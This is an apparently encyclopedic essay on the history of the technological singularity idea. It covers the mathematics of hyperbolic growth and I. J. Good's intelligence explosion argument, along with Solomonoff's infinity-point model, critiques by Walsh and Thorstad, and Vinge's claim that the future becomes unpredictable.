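# The technological singularity: how the idea arose, why its proponents were so sure, and how it gave way to the study of AI risk

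## What the word singularity means and where it came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future moment at which machines become more intelligent than people and human affairs change beyond recognition. Many authors add that the machines would then improve themselves faster than people could follow, but there has never been agreement on which part of the description is essential. The statistician I. J. Good described this runaway self-improvement in 1965 without using the word "singularity". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, introduced the word in the early 1980s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in 2005 with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. For decades people discussed it mostly outside universities, in novels, magazines and internet forums. Much of the present concern about dangerous AI developed in those same circles. In 2026,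 several leaders of AI companies announced that the singularity had begun.

Vinge borrowed the word from mathematics and physics, where it has exact meanings. A lot of imprecise talk about the singularity comes from confusing those meanings with each other.

### Growth that reaches infinity on a date

Take a quantity x that grows over time t. In exponential growth, the speed of growth is proportional to the size already reached:

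dx/dt = kx

Here k is a constant. The solution is x = x₀e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting value. The doubling time is fixed at about 0.69/k, so a quantity that doubles in fifty years will double again in the next fifty. The physicist Victor Yakovenko notes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) that an exponential function grows without limit but has no singularity at any finite time, meaning that it does not become infinite at any date.

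Now make the speed of growth proportional to the square of the size:

dx/dt = kx²

The easiest way to solve this is to watch 1/x instead of x. The rate of change of 1/x is −(1/x²)(dx/dt), which comes to −k, so 1/x falls in a straight line. A line that slopes downward hits zero on a definite date. Call that date T. Then 1/x = k(T − t), and so

x = 1/(k(T − t))

As t approaches T, the denominator approaches zero and x grows without limit. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, and they call the growth leading up to it hyperbolic, after the shape of its curve.

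For an example with numbers, let k = 1/100 and T = 100, with time in years, so that x = 100/(100 − t). The quantity starts at 1 and doubles at t = 50, again at t = 75, and again at t = 87.5. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Since 50 + 25 + 12.5 and so on add up to 100, infinitely many doublings fit in before year 100. An exponential curve that also starts at 1 and also doubles in the first fifty years does nothing of the kind:

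| Year t | Hyperbolic, 100/(100 − t) | Exponential, doubling every 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 75 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 87.5 | 8 | 3.4 |
| 99 | 100 | 3.9 |
| 100 | no value | 4 |

For the first half of the century an observer with slightly noisy data could hardly tell the two curves apart. By the end, one of them has quadrupled and the other has no value at all. (After year 100 the hyperbolic formula yields negative numbers.)

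Johansen and Sornette (2001) showed in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that growth need not follow the square exactly for this to happen. The percentage growth rate only has to rise with some positive power of the size, however small. They proposed that more people produce more technology, which lets the earth feed more people, so the percentage rate rises instead of staying constant. The historical figures look like this for a long stretch. World population reached 1 billion in 1804, 2 billion in 1927 and 4 billion in 1974, so one doubling took 123 years and the next took 47.

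In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to population data and found that it ran to infinity in 2026. As a joke, they set doomsday on Friday, 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. The date has now passed and the population is still finite, but the fit was reasonable. Yakovenko repeated it with modern data and found that a hyperbola describes the years from about 1700 to 2000 well, with the singularity in 2030. After 2000 the data bend away from the curve, and Yakovenko expects a peak around 2030 instead of the infinity the formula gives.

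When a formula works for three centuries and then forecasts something impossible, Johansen and Sornette take this as a sign that some change of regime lies ahead. They argue that singularities are always idealisations and do not occur in nature. That seems right, but the singularity shows only roughly where the formula must fail, not what will happen instead, which in the case of population was that people had fewer children.

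Moore's law is the growth curve mentioned most often in writing on the technological singularity. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a computer chip had been doubling about every year, and in 1975 he changed the figure to about every two years. This growth is exponential, so Moore's law by itself does not lead to a singularity, however long it continues.

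Growth leads to a singularity only if it feeds back on its own speed. The philosopher David Chalmers sets out the standard argument for this, called the "speed explosion". Suppose that the researchers who design computer chips are themselves programs running on those chips, and that each doubling of speed takes them two years of work as they experience it. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings ends after four years. Growth that is exponential in the researchers' subjective time is therefore hyperbolic in calendar time. Chalmers (2010) immediately adds in *The Singularity* that the laws of physics rule out infinite speed, so the argument could at most deliver speed near the physical limits. That would still be an enormous change if the limits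 are as far above human brains as Chalmers thinks likely.

### Other singularities in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is any point where a function stops behaving regularly, so the word covers more than infinite growth. A sharp corner in a graph can count as one. Johansen and Sornette give a case where the population stays finite at the critical date and only its rate of growth goes to infinity.

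In complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers, 1/z has a mild singularity at zero, where the function grows without bound from every direction. An essential singularity, such as the one e^(1/z) has at z = 0, is much more erratic. In every neighbourhood of that point, however small, e^(1/z) takes every complex value except zero infinitely many times, so it approaches no limit there, finite or infinite.

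According to physicists' equations, a black hole has a singularity at its centre, a point where a star's whole mass is concentrated and its density becomes infinite. At such a point, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry, a graph "ceases to give physically useful or meaningful results". Neither light nor any other signal can escape from inside the event horizon, the boundary around the singularity. The horizon blocks an outsider's view, so writers who compare the future to a black hole because nobody can see into it are describing the horizon, even if they call it the singularity.

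Vinge, who taught mathematics in San Diego, knew all this and chose the word with some care. His slides, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge, 2005), give two analogies. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, though "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly, so what lies beyond is harder to know. The slides also call it "the apocalyptic endpoint of radical optimism", with a smiley. Vinge was less careful in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the best-known statement of the idea, which describes the change as "an exponential runaway", although exponential growth never reaches a singularity.

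*We need a better word than "Singularity"*, a post on the weblog Brad Ideas, objects to borrowing the term because the path through such a change would be continuous. The invention of language was a comparable break, since no creature without speech could have understood poetry, yet nobody could point to the second when it occurred. On this view, the word is inaccurate to readers who know the mathematics and meaningless to those who don't. The objection about continuity is fair against anyone who expects a literal instant. It has less force against Vinge's own explanation, in which people lose the ability to model what comes next, since that could happen over a decade as well as in an afternoon.

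### What Ulam wrote about von Neumann

Popular histories usually start the story earlier, with John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who founded game theory and helped design the first electronic computers. In September 2014, Wikipedia's article *Technological singularity* credited him with coining the term. Singularity Weblog's *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity* goes further and presents him as the source of the whole idea. A list of AI quotations in Forbes gave the key sentence as von Neumann's own words from 1958, but he had died the year before, as Smith pointed out in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*.

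The sentence comes from *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), a long memorial article that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, von Neumann's friend of twenty-five years, wrote for the American Mathematical Society. It appears on the fifth page, just before a paragraph on von Neumann's sense of humour, among other recollections of his character, such as his love of gossip, his skill at chairing committees and his belief that mathematical powers decline after about 26. Ulam first recalls that von Neumann once worried that civilisation might come to value abstract science less, and quotes him directly: "The interests of humanity may change". He then mentions another conversation, which centred on "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and on changes in how people live, which give the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which "human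 affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

Ulam puts no quotation marks around the remark, though he had used them for the one just before it, and he gives no date. He does not make clear whether he or von Neumann came up with the word. Both would have known the technical meaning of "essential singularity", and the wild behavior of e^(1/z) near zero would suit a future that follows no trend, but "essential" may equally well be ordinary English. The sentence does not mention computers or intelligence, and Ulam does not connect the singularity with von Neumann's work on computing machines and automata when he discusses that work three pages later.

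The nearest evidence of what the conversation was about is *Can we survive technology* (von Neumann, 1955), an essay published in Fortune magazine that June. It argues that technology was accelerating while the earth stayed the same size. For two centuries, faster machines had mostly led people to do things on a larger scale, over more territory, and now the territory had run out. The essay covers nuclear weapons, energy that might become as free as air, automation, and deliberate control of the climate, which von Neumann expected within decades and feared as a weapon. It describes computers as devices with up to 10,000 vacuum tubes, useful for accounting, planning and running factories, and does not suggest that they might come to outthink the people who made them.

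One premise of the essay conflicts with the later idea of a speed explosion. Von Neumann explains that greater speed had led to larger scale because most time scales are "fixed by human reaction times", along with habit and psychology. The speed explosion depends on dropping that assumption and letting machines set the pace. Von Neumann did know how fast computers were improving. In a short article on atomic defence from the same period, he estimated that their total capacity had nearly doubled every year since 1945, a thousandfold gain in a decade. This anticipated Moore's law by ten years, but the use he proposed for the added capacity was calculating the paths of shells and missiles.

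Von Neumann was certainly worried. Ulam reports that after the Second World War, von Neumann thought another calamity extremely likely and almost immediate, and was wrong. In the Fortune essay, von Neumann warned that technological upheavals cannot be predicted, that banning dangerous technologies would not work, and that "for progress there is no cure". Poundstone (2019), in *The doomsday calculation*, suggests that the singularity in the conversation Ulam recalled could be another name for doomsday. That reading fits von Neumann's outlook, but Ulam's sentence is too short to prove it. The two mathematicians both thought hard about computers and may also have talked privately about machines outgrowing people, but Ulam's text does not show that they did. Nothing else in his passage or in the 1955 essay supports the common claim that von Neumann forecast machine superintelligence.

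In his 1993 essay, Vinge quotes Ulam's sentence but remarks that von Neumann seems to be thinking of "normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential to the singularity. The popular version kept von Neumann's name but dropped this qualification, and so made a claim that Vinge never did.

### From a 1982 panel to the New Yorker

The best record of the word's later history is the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, which collects dated quotations. In one, from the January 2001 issue of the magazine Locus, Vinge said he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He recalled realising there that once a machine matched human intelligence, things would very soon be different, and in some sense unknowable, because people would no longer be the ones doing the inventing. Vinge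 gave this account nineteen years after the panel, and there is no transcript to check it against.

Vinge first used the word in print in January 1983, in a column of about 900 words in the science magazine Omni. He lists the column in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". In it he still uses the word as a comparison, writing that history will reach "a kind of singularity" and that people will be no more able to see through it than through the "knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole. The dictionary's editors have asked readers for earlier uses, but as of November 2023 the first they listed was still from 1983. They evidently do not count Ulam's sentence as the same sense of the word, although Vinge mentions it in the Locus interview they quote.

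The dictionary's first quotation from fiction is from 1989, but Vinge wrote about the singularity earlier, in his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*. Its characters skip over the singularity in suspended animation and find an empty earth afterward. *Murder in deep time* (2009), a review on the website of the book's publisher, Tor, credits the novel with introducing the idea. It was the first novel to do so, but the Omni column is three years older.

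The meaning soon began to change. In the 1989 quotation, from a story by Stiegler in the magazine Analog, a character explains that Singularity is a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up will overwhelm people. The definition no longer mentions superhuman intelligence, and the character credits the notion to "Vernor and Vinge", as if they were two people. By 1994 the word was familiar enough for a writer in Science Fiction Eye to make fun of believers, describing them as suffering from an illness that made them excitedly dismiss microelectronics and genetic engineering as doomed industries. Two years later a character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Stone Canal* proposed to control the singularity, as people had learned to control fire and lightning. In his 1997 nonfiction book *The Spike*, Damien Broderick expected the upheaval around 2050, or perhaps 2030.

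General magazines took up the word later, though not as late as the dictionary suggests. The dictionary quotes only one, the New Yorker of April 2011, after the computer Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. But Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet includes a 1995 Wired interview with Vinge, which explains that the name fits because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". The New Yorker piece instead credits the phrase to Kurzweil and defines the singularity as the moment when artificial intelligence becomes at least as strong as human intelligence.

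In under thirty years, the word had come to mean three things. The first is runaway self-improvement, in which machines design better machines, as Good had proposed. The second, which Vinge contributed, is a future that people can't predict because something smarter than them is driving events. The third is accelerating technological progress, which Kurzweil drew as curves, and it is the only one of the three that Ulam's sentence clearly describes.

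## Machines that design better machines

Before computers existed, people already feared that machines would overtake them, but an explanation of how one machine might lead to a better one came much later.

### Forerunners

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer who was then farming sheep in New Zealand, sent a Christchurch newspaper a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines". He argued that machines were evolving far faster than animals, and that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He proposed destroying every machine at once, though he may not have meant it seriously. People still make all the improvements in Butler's letter, but in John W. Campbell's 1932 story "The Last Evolution" machines answer an invasion from space by designing one better machine after another, and they outlive the human race.

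Alan Turing, who had laid the foundations of computer science in the 1930s, thought that machines able to think at all would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He said this in a 1951 lecture, quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). Turing expected the machines to improve mainly by learning, and his argument did not depend on machines designing their successors.

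Prasad (2019), in *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis*, traces the idea further back, to Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician and revolutionary. Prasad's argument starts from Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose that many people vote independently on whether a statement is true, and that each has the same probability p, greater than one half, of being right. The majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. If p is 0.6, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 voters about 98 per cent.

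Prasad treats this as part of a feedback loop. Better collective judgement improves education, which raises p, and medicine, which raises the number of voters. Both changes improve judgement again. Condorcet described the loop between science and education in a sketch of human progress that he wrote while hiding from arrest during the Terror. He also predicted there that the average human life would keep lengthening for ever, which sounds like Kurzweil. But the theorem is a poor model of an explosion, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Going from 11 voters to 101 adds 23 percentage points, and any further increase in voters could add only two more. The loop also contains no machines. Condorcet has a fair claim to the idea of progress that feeds on itself, but that idea is much broader than Good's argument.

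### Good's argument

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on German naval codes during the Second World War, arrived at the idea of an intelligence explosion in stages. He cited his own 1951 book review as an early statement of it. His research report for IBM, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), already contains the central step: once a machine is good enough, people can put it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" will follow. Good thought the result would be either a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings".

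Three years later, in a short chapter called *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) suggested that engineers first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. They could then probably match a human baby at many times the expense, and "the baby Newton and better" for a little more money. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

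The famous version is Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It is more than fifty pages long, and most of them concern how brains store and recall meaning. The argument takes up three sentences near the beginning:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
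3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step does not follow from the second. By definition the machine is a better designer than any person, but it may still be unable to design something better than itself. A machine a hundred times as able as the best engineer might face a design problem a thousand times as hard as the engineer's. An explosion also takes more than one improvement, so the fourth step needs a premise that Good never states, that each gain in intelligence makes the next gain at least as easy.

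Good was confident all the same. In his conclusions he calls it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine", but he hardly argues for it. The closest he comes is a remark, made while discussing what the machine would be worth, that it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He takes an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world and suggests a million times as much for the machine, "although the sign is uncertain". He adds that people might become redundant and that the machines might feel pain.

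In his best-known sentence, Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later authors often leave out this condition. *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, by the AI researcher Walsh (2016), for instance, ends the quotation just before it. Good's own conclusions also repeat the line about the last invention without the condition. Still, he raised the problem of control both in this sentence and in 1959, contrary to the story that early authors never thought about the danger, though he had no plan for a machine that was not docile.

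### Gains that shrink and gains that grow

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the unstated premise. Suppose a machine's first redesign of itself gains 10 points on some scale of intelligence, and each later gain is r times the one before. The gains are then 10, 10r, 10r² and so on. If r is less than 1, their total never exceeds 10/(1 − r), however many generations follow. That limit is 50 points when r is 0.8. If r is 1.2, the total grows without limit.

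| Generations | Total gain, r = 0.8 | Total gain, r = 1 | Total gain, r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33.6 | 50 | 74.4 |
| 10 | 44.6 | 100 | 260 |
| 20 | 49.4 | 200 | 1,867 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 500 | about 455,000 |

After five generations the columns still look rather alike, so a company watching its first few self-improving systems might have trouble telling which column they matched.

When r = 1, there is no ceiling either, but each generation gains the same amount, which hardly counts as an explosion unless the generations also come faster and faster. A ceiling could also be high. If the first redesign gained 1,000 points and r were 0.8, the machines would level off 5,000 points above where they started, which might be enough to put them far ahead of people. Good had considered in 1962 that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. He thought it unlikely, and added that if there was one,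 specially bred human geniuses might find a way past it.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

The argument so far leaves out how long each generation of machines takes. Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the 1956 Dartmouth summer meeting usually considered the start of AI research, added a timescale. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumes that machines already have roughly human problem-solving ability in science and that the cost of computing halves every four years. He estimates that at most several thousand creative people are responsible for progress in computer science, and supposes that ten thousand machines could match them.

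Let c be the size of the research community, counting people and machines together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. R is the rate of spending, scaled so that R = 1 would buy machines equal to the whole human community in one year at the starting price. Solomonoff then assumes:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The community grows by whatever the money buys, and computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers working on it. The constant A is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so a community of size 1 halves the cost of computing every four years.

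The second equation is the same as dx/dt = Acx. Replacing x on the right-hand side with (dc/dt)/R gives dx/dt = (A/R)c(dc/dt), which integrates to x = 1 + (A/2R)(c² − 1). Putting that back into the first equation leaves

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

The growth now depends on the square of the size, so it is hyperbolic, and c becomes infinite at a finite time T. Solomonoff gives T as 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. (The exact integrals are about a tenth of a year shorter.) Cutting the budget to a hundredth delays the infinity by only 17 years, because most of the growth comes from the loop.

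To estimate a date, he guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion then, but forty years of falling prices would bring that down to $100 million. With spending of $10 million a year (R = 0.1), the "infinity point" would follow about eleven years later, around 2036.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down, and claimed only that the community would probably grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. Even that requires very fast progress. In his own equations, with R = 0.1, the community reaches ten times its original size about fourteen months before the infinity and a hundred times about six weeks before it, when the price of computing is halving every two weeks. He saw that the continued fall in price was the weak point,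 and wrote that for undiscovered technologies "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

Solomonoff was also uneasy that a research community a hundred times as large might produce a century's worth of inventions in one year. He hoped the machines could explain each new technology to people, and thought people would be foolish to use any they could not understand.

In *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a revision of a 1996 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, leaves out budget and head count and considers only speed. He asks what happens to a two-year doubling time "when computer-based AIs are doing the research". Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the whole series ends after four years. This is the speed explosion that Chalmers later set out. After ten doublings the researchers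 think at 1,024 times their original speed, and the eleventh takes seventeen hours, during which somebody has to design a new chip, manufacture it and move the researchers onto it.

### Factories, atoms and fast-thinking dogs

The main critics of the argument object to the growth that is supposed to follow human-level AI. Their case does not depend on machines staying below that level. Walsh, writing in 2016, expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years, and the philosopher David Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence.

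The figure of seventeen hours is easy to criticize. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) points out that a process can go no faster than its slowest part allows. If nine tenths of the work speeds up without limit and one tenth does not speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Better computers require mines, factories, equipment and electricity, and Thorstad doubts that anyone could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight.

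Suppose Yudkowsky's series includes such a bottleneck, so that 18 of the 24 months in the first doubling are thinking and the other 6 are construction, which never gets any faster. The doublings now take 24 months, 15 months, 10.5 months, 8.25 months and so on, approaching 6 months. Growth no longer becomes infinite at any date and instead approaches an ordinary exponential. But ten doublings still take only eight years, compared with four in Yudkowsky's series. The bottleneck therefore rules out a singularity in the mathematical sense, but it weakens the case for expecting enormous change much less, unless construction takes up most of the time to begin with.

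Defenders also argue that AI systems could avoid the need for factories by improving their programs without new chips. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI systems that can fully automate AI development might produce dramatically better systems within months on a fixed stock of computers. Forethought nevertheless counts that fixed stock as one of two major obstacles.

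Progress faces physical limits as well as delays. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing them more densely makes chips overheat, and that a new chip factory costs billions. Walsh adds the speed of light as a limit, and suggests that intelligence may have limits too, just as the size of a primate's brain seems to limit how many stable relationships the animal can maintain. He also mentions problems that no computer can solve, however fast.

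Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answers that the limits may be too far off to matter. This reply works well for unsolvable problems, since a machine doesn't have to solve them to count as superintelligent and plenty of other hard problems remain. For the physical limits, Yampolskiy also speculates that the constants of nature might be changing, perhaps faster than machines improve, but this does little to support his reply. Walsh's own position is more cautious than his title. He sees no reason to think either that human intelligence is near the limit or that the limit is far above it.

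Walsh also doubts that speed amounts to intelligence. Adapting an idea of Vinge's, he says that a faster-thinking dog would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy replies that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play decently, and that nobody will know until someone simulates one. A simpler answer is that the researchers in the speed explosion already match human scientists before they speed up, so the comparison should be with a fast-thinking engineer. An engineer who could put a thousand years of thought into next year's chip would be useful, even if some of that time went to waiting for experiments.

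### Whether ideas get harder to find

Speed does not establish the premise about returns. Walsh thinks most AI systems so far have improved quickly at first and then with great difficulty. He writes that if each improvement is half the one before, a system will never more than double its original intelligence. In this example, r = 0.5 and the first gain is half the starting level.

Yampolskiy replies that shrinking gains need not have a limit. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on grows past every number, although each term is smaller than the last. The sum grows extremely slowly, needing 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20. The example refutes the claim that diminishing returns always lead to a limit, but it doesn't support an explosion.

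Thorstad has better evidence than Walsh had. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. According to economists he cites, the research needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad thinks machines would run into the same trouble, because the problem is what makes the work difficult, regardless of who is doing it.

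These figures undermine the older arguments. In Solomonoff's equations, a research community eighteen times as large would make computing improve eighteen times as fast, but the actual pace stayed roughly the same. A similar problem affects a model in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom calculates the rate of improvement by dividing the effort going into AI by its "recalcitrance", the amount of effort that each unit of improvement requires. The model assumes that recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, so intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom supported the assumption about recalcitrance with Moore's law, supposing that roughly constant effort had produced the doublings, but Thorstad points out that the effort was far from constant.

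Ideas were getting harder to find, but the same figures show that computing power grew much faster than the difficulty did. At the Moore's law rate of one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteenfold, which is a little over four doublings, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of the number of transistors. If twice the computing power could do the work of twice as many researchers, each doubling of research effort would yield more than enough computing power for the next. Putting the five-to-one ratio into Solomonoff's equations delays the infinity point without removing it.

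Forethought makes a similar comparison for AI software and finds that the software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing. In its model, that is enough to overcome diminishing returns and make progress accelerate. So a critic has to show that returns diminish fast enough to prevent acceleration, and Thorstad's chip figures suggest that in one important case they did not.

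Thorstad denies that more computing power brings a proportional increase in intelligence. He cites a survey of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil, in which exponential increases in computing power led only to linear improvements in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

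Whether progress looks "linear" depends on the scale. Players of chess and Go measure strength in Elo points, and a lead of 400 points means that the stronger player can expect to score ten times as much as the opponent. A straight line in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. Walsh himself notes that exponential growth in intelligence is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists this point among his objections to the singularity, and judges the whole set "far from conclusive". The point seems to count equally against both sides, since choosing a unit for intelligence can't settle whether it will explode. Good's argument depends on how much useful AI research a system can do, which is narrower than intelligence and easier to define.

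### Doing a task and getting better at it

Walsh considers one of his strongest objections to be that skill at a task is different from the ability to improve that skill. People find it much easier to get better at one thing than to get better at learning in general, and average IQ has risen only slowly over a century. He complains that Chalmers simply assumes that whoever builds a human-level machine by machine learning will soon be able to improve the learning method.

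Thorstad makes a related objection to the premise that more intelligent designers make proportionally better machines. Chalmers supports this premise by comparing Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would not have. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but did not design computers, since a person can be highly intelligent without having a talent for design.

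Yampolskiy answers Walsh by defining a superintelligent machine as better than people at everything, including AI research, so if anyone can improve intelligence, such a machine can. He still calls Walsh's objection probably the strongest of all, since nobody knows how far intelligence can be improved. Good's argument can be defended in the same way, because he counts machine design among the activities at which an ultraintelligent machine surpasses everyone. The objection has more force against the systems that come before such machines, which may be brilliant at many tasks but mediocre at research.

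Walsh pointed out in 2016 that deep learning had become very good at recognising speech and images but had not helped to improve deep learning itself, and that people had made every improvement to its algorithms. His point is now out of date, because AI systems do part of the research.

Walsh also asks why the human level should be a tipping point, since it is only one point on a line from cockroach to mouse to person. Yampolskiy answers that a person with unlimited time and paper can compute whatever any computer can, which puts people in a special class. But any laptop with enough memory is in that class too, and laptops do not redesign themselves. A more modest answer is that human researchers improve AI at present, so the threshold comes where machines begin to do a large share of that work. That could be well below the human level in some respects and well above it in others. Walsh allows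 that some such threshold may exist. We would need measurements to find where it lies and how much machines speed up AI progress after they cross it.

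## Vinge's claim that the future becomes unpredictable

Good explained how machines might far surpass human intelligence. Vernor Vinge was more concerned with what people could predict about the future after that point, and he usually said they could predict nothing. He still made quite a few predictions himself, and when criticized he defended a weaker claim than the one he is known for.

### The novelist's problem

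In his Omni column of January 1983, Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding". He made the same point by comparing the change to a black hole. In the passage, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes, Vinge, himself a science fiction writer, added that the singularity already "haunts" a number of writers in the genre because it makes realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible. He argued that anyone who wants to set a story more than a century ahead needs to include a nuclear war that holds progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

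A novelist who knows no engineering can write about engineers after some reading. Writing a character far more intelligent than the author is harder, because the character should have ideas that the author can't have. The author can spend a month on a reply that the character gives in a second, or choose the solution first and add the clues afterward, but these tricks only make the character look quick or well informed.

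Vinge ran into the difficulty early. He told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in a 2003 interview that the first story he sold in the United States, "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), was about amplified intelligence. Its hero is a chimpanzee linked to a computer. Vinge then tried to sell a story about a person with the same advantage to the editor John W. Campbell, who had written about self-improving machines in 1932. Campbell rejected it and told Vinge that he couldn't write that story and neither could anyone else.

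In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge avoided the problem by not depicting the singularity. Travellers emerging from suspended animation have to reconstruct it from what is left. They find that inventions that had once taken years were taking months, then days, before the record stops. As Stewart Brand (1999) recounts in *The Clock of the Long Now*, the characters define the singularity as "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied", and add that the new models are beyond human intelligence. In an afterword, Vinge predicted that the same thing would happen in reality during his readers' lifetimes. For *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), he divided the galaxy into zones, in some of which advanced machines or minds can't work, so that he could write about people on a human scale alongside something like gods.

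Novelists' trouble depicting the future is fairly weak evidence that it can't be forecast, since a novel needs motives, conversation and believable detail that a forecast can do without. Vinge did not always distinguish between depicting the future and forecasting it.

### The rise of humankind as a precedent

Vinge's 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he wrote for a symposium sponsored by NASA, gives the claim an argument. It starts with four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

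- Engineers build a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than any person.
- A large computer network "wakes up", together with the people who use it.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

Only the last of these does not depend largely on better computer hardware.

Vinge compared the singularity with the rise of humankind, and admitted that he had only analogies to offer about what would happen a month or two afterward. Animals adapt and sometimes invent things, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each variation on living creatures, a generation at a time, so that "the world acts as its own simulator". People can try out possibilities in their heads and drop the bad ones before acting, which Vinge thought let them solve many problems thousands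 of times faster. Machines would run such trials much faster still, so he expected the step from people to superhuman machines to be as large as the step from animals to people.

Vinge treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity, while many later writers required only fast progress. He reasoned that if people remain the only inventors, they also have to understand and use what they invent, so the capacity of human minds limits the whole process. He thought this would end in a "glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He cites the biologist Gunther Stent, who had argued in 1969 that progress was approaching its end.

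The event would limit foresight for the same reason. Human inventors can surprise forecasters, but forecasters can usually follow the inventors' reasoning afterward and learn from it. Once something smarter than people does the inventing, forecasters would have to anticipate reasoning that may be beyond any person. According to Vinge, science fiction writers were the first to feel this as "an opaque wall across the future". Others later called it a prediction horizon, and Vinge accepted that name for part of what he meant.

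Brand saw a danger in the idea itself, because people who believe that everything past the next few decades is unknowable may stop planning for it. He thought they might also begin to admire haste and mistake recklessness for decisiveness.

### Thinking faster and thinking better

The essay distinguishes two kinds of superhuman mind. One kind, weak superhumanity, has roughly human ability but runs faster. Vinge imagines a mind that thinks a million times as fast as the people outside, so that a week of their time would last about 19,000 years for it. He guesses that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time.

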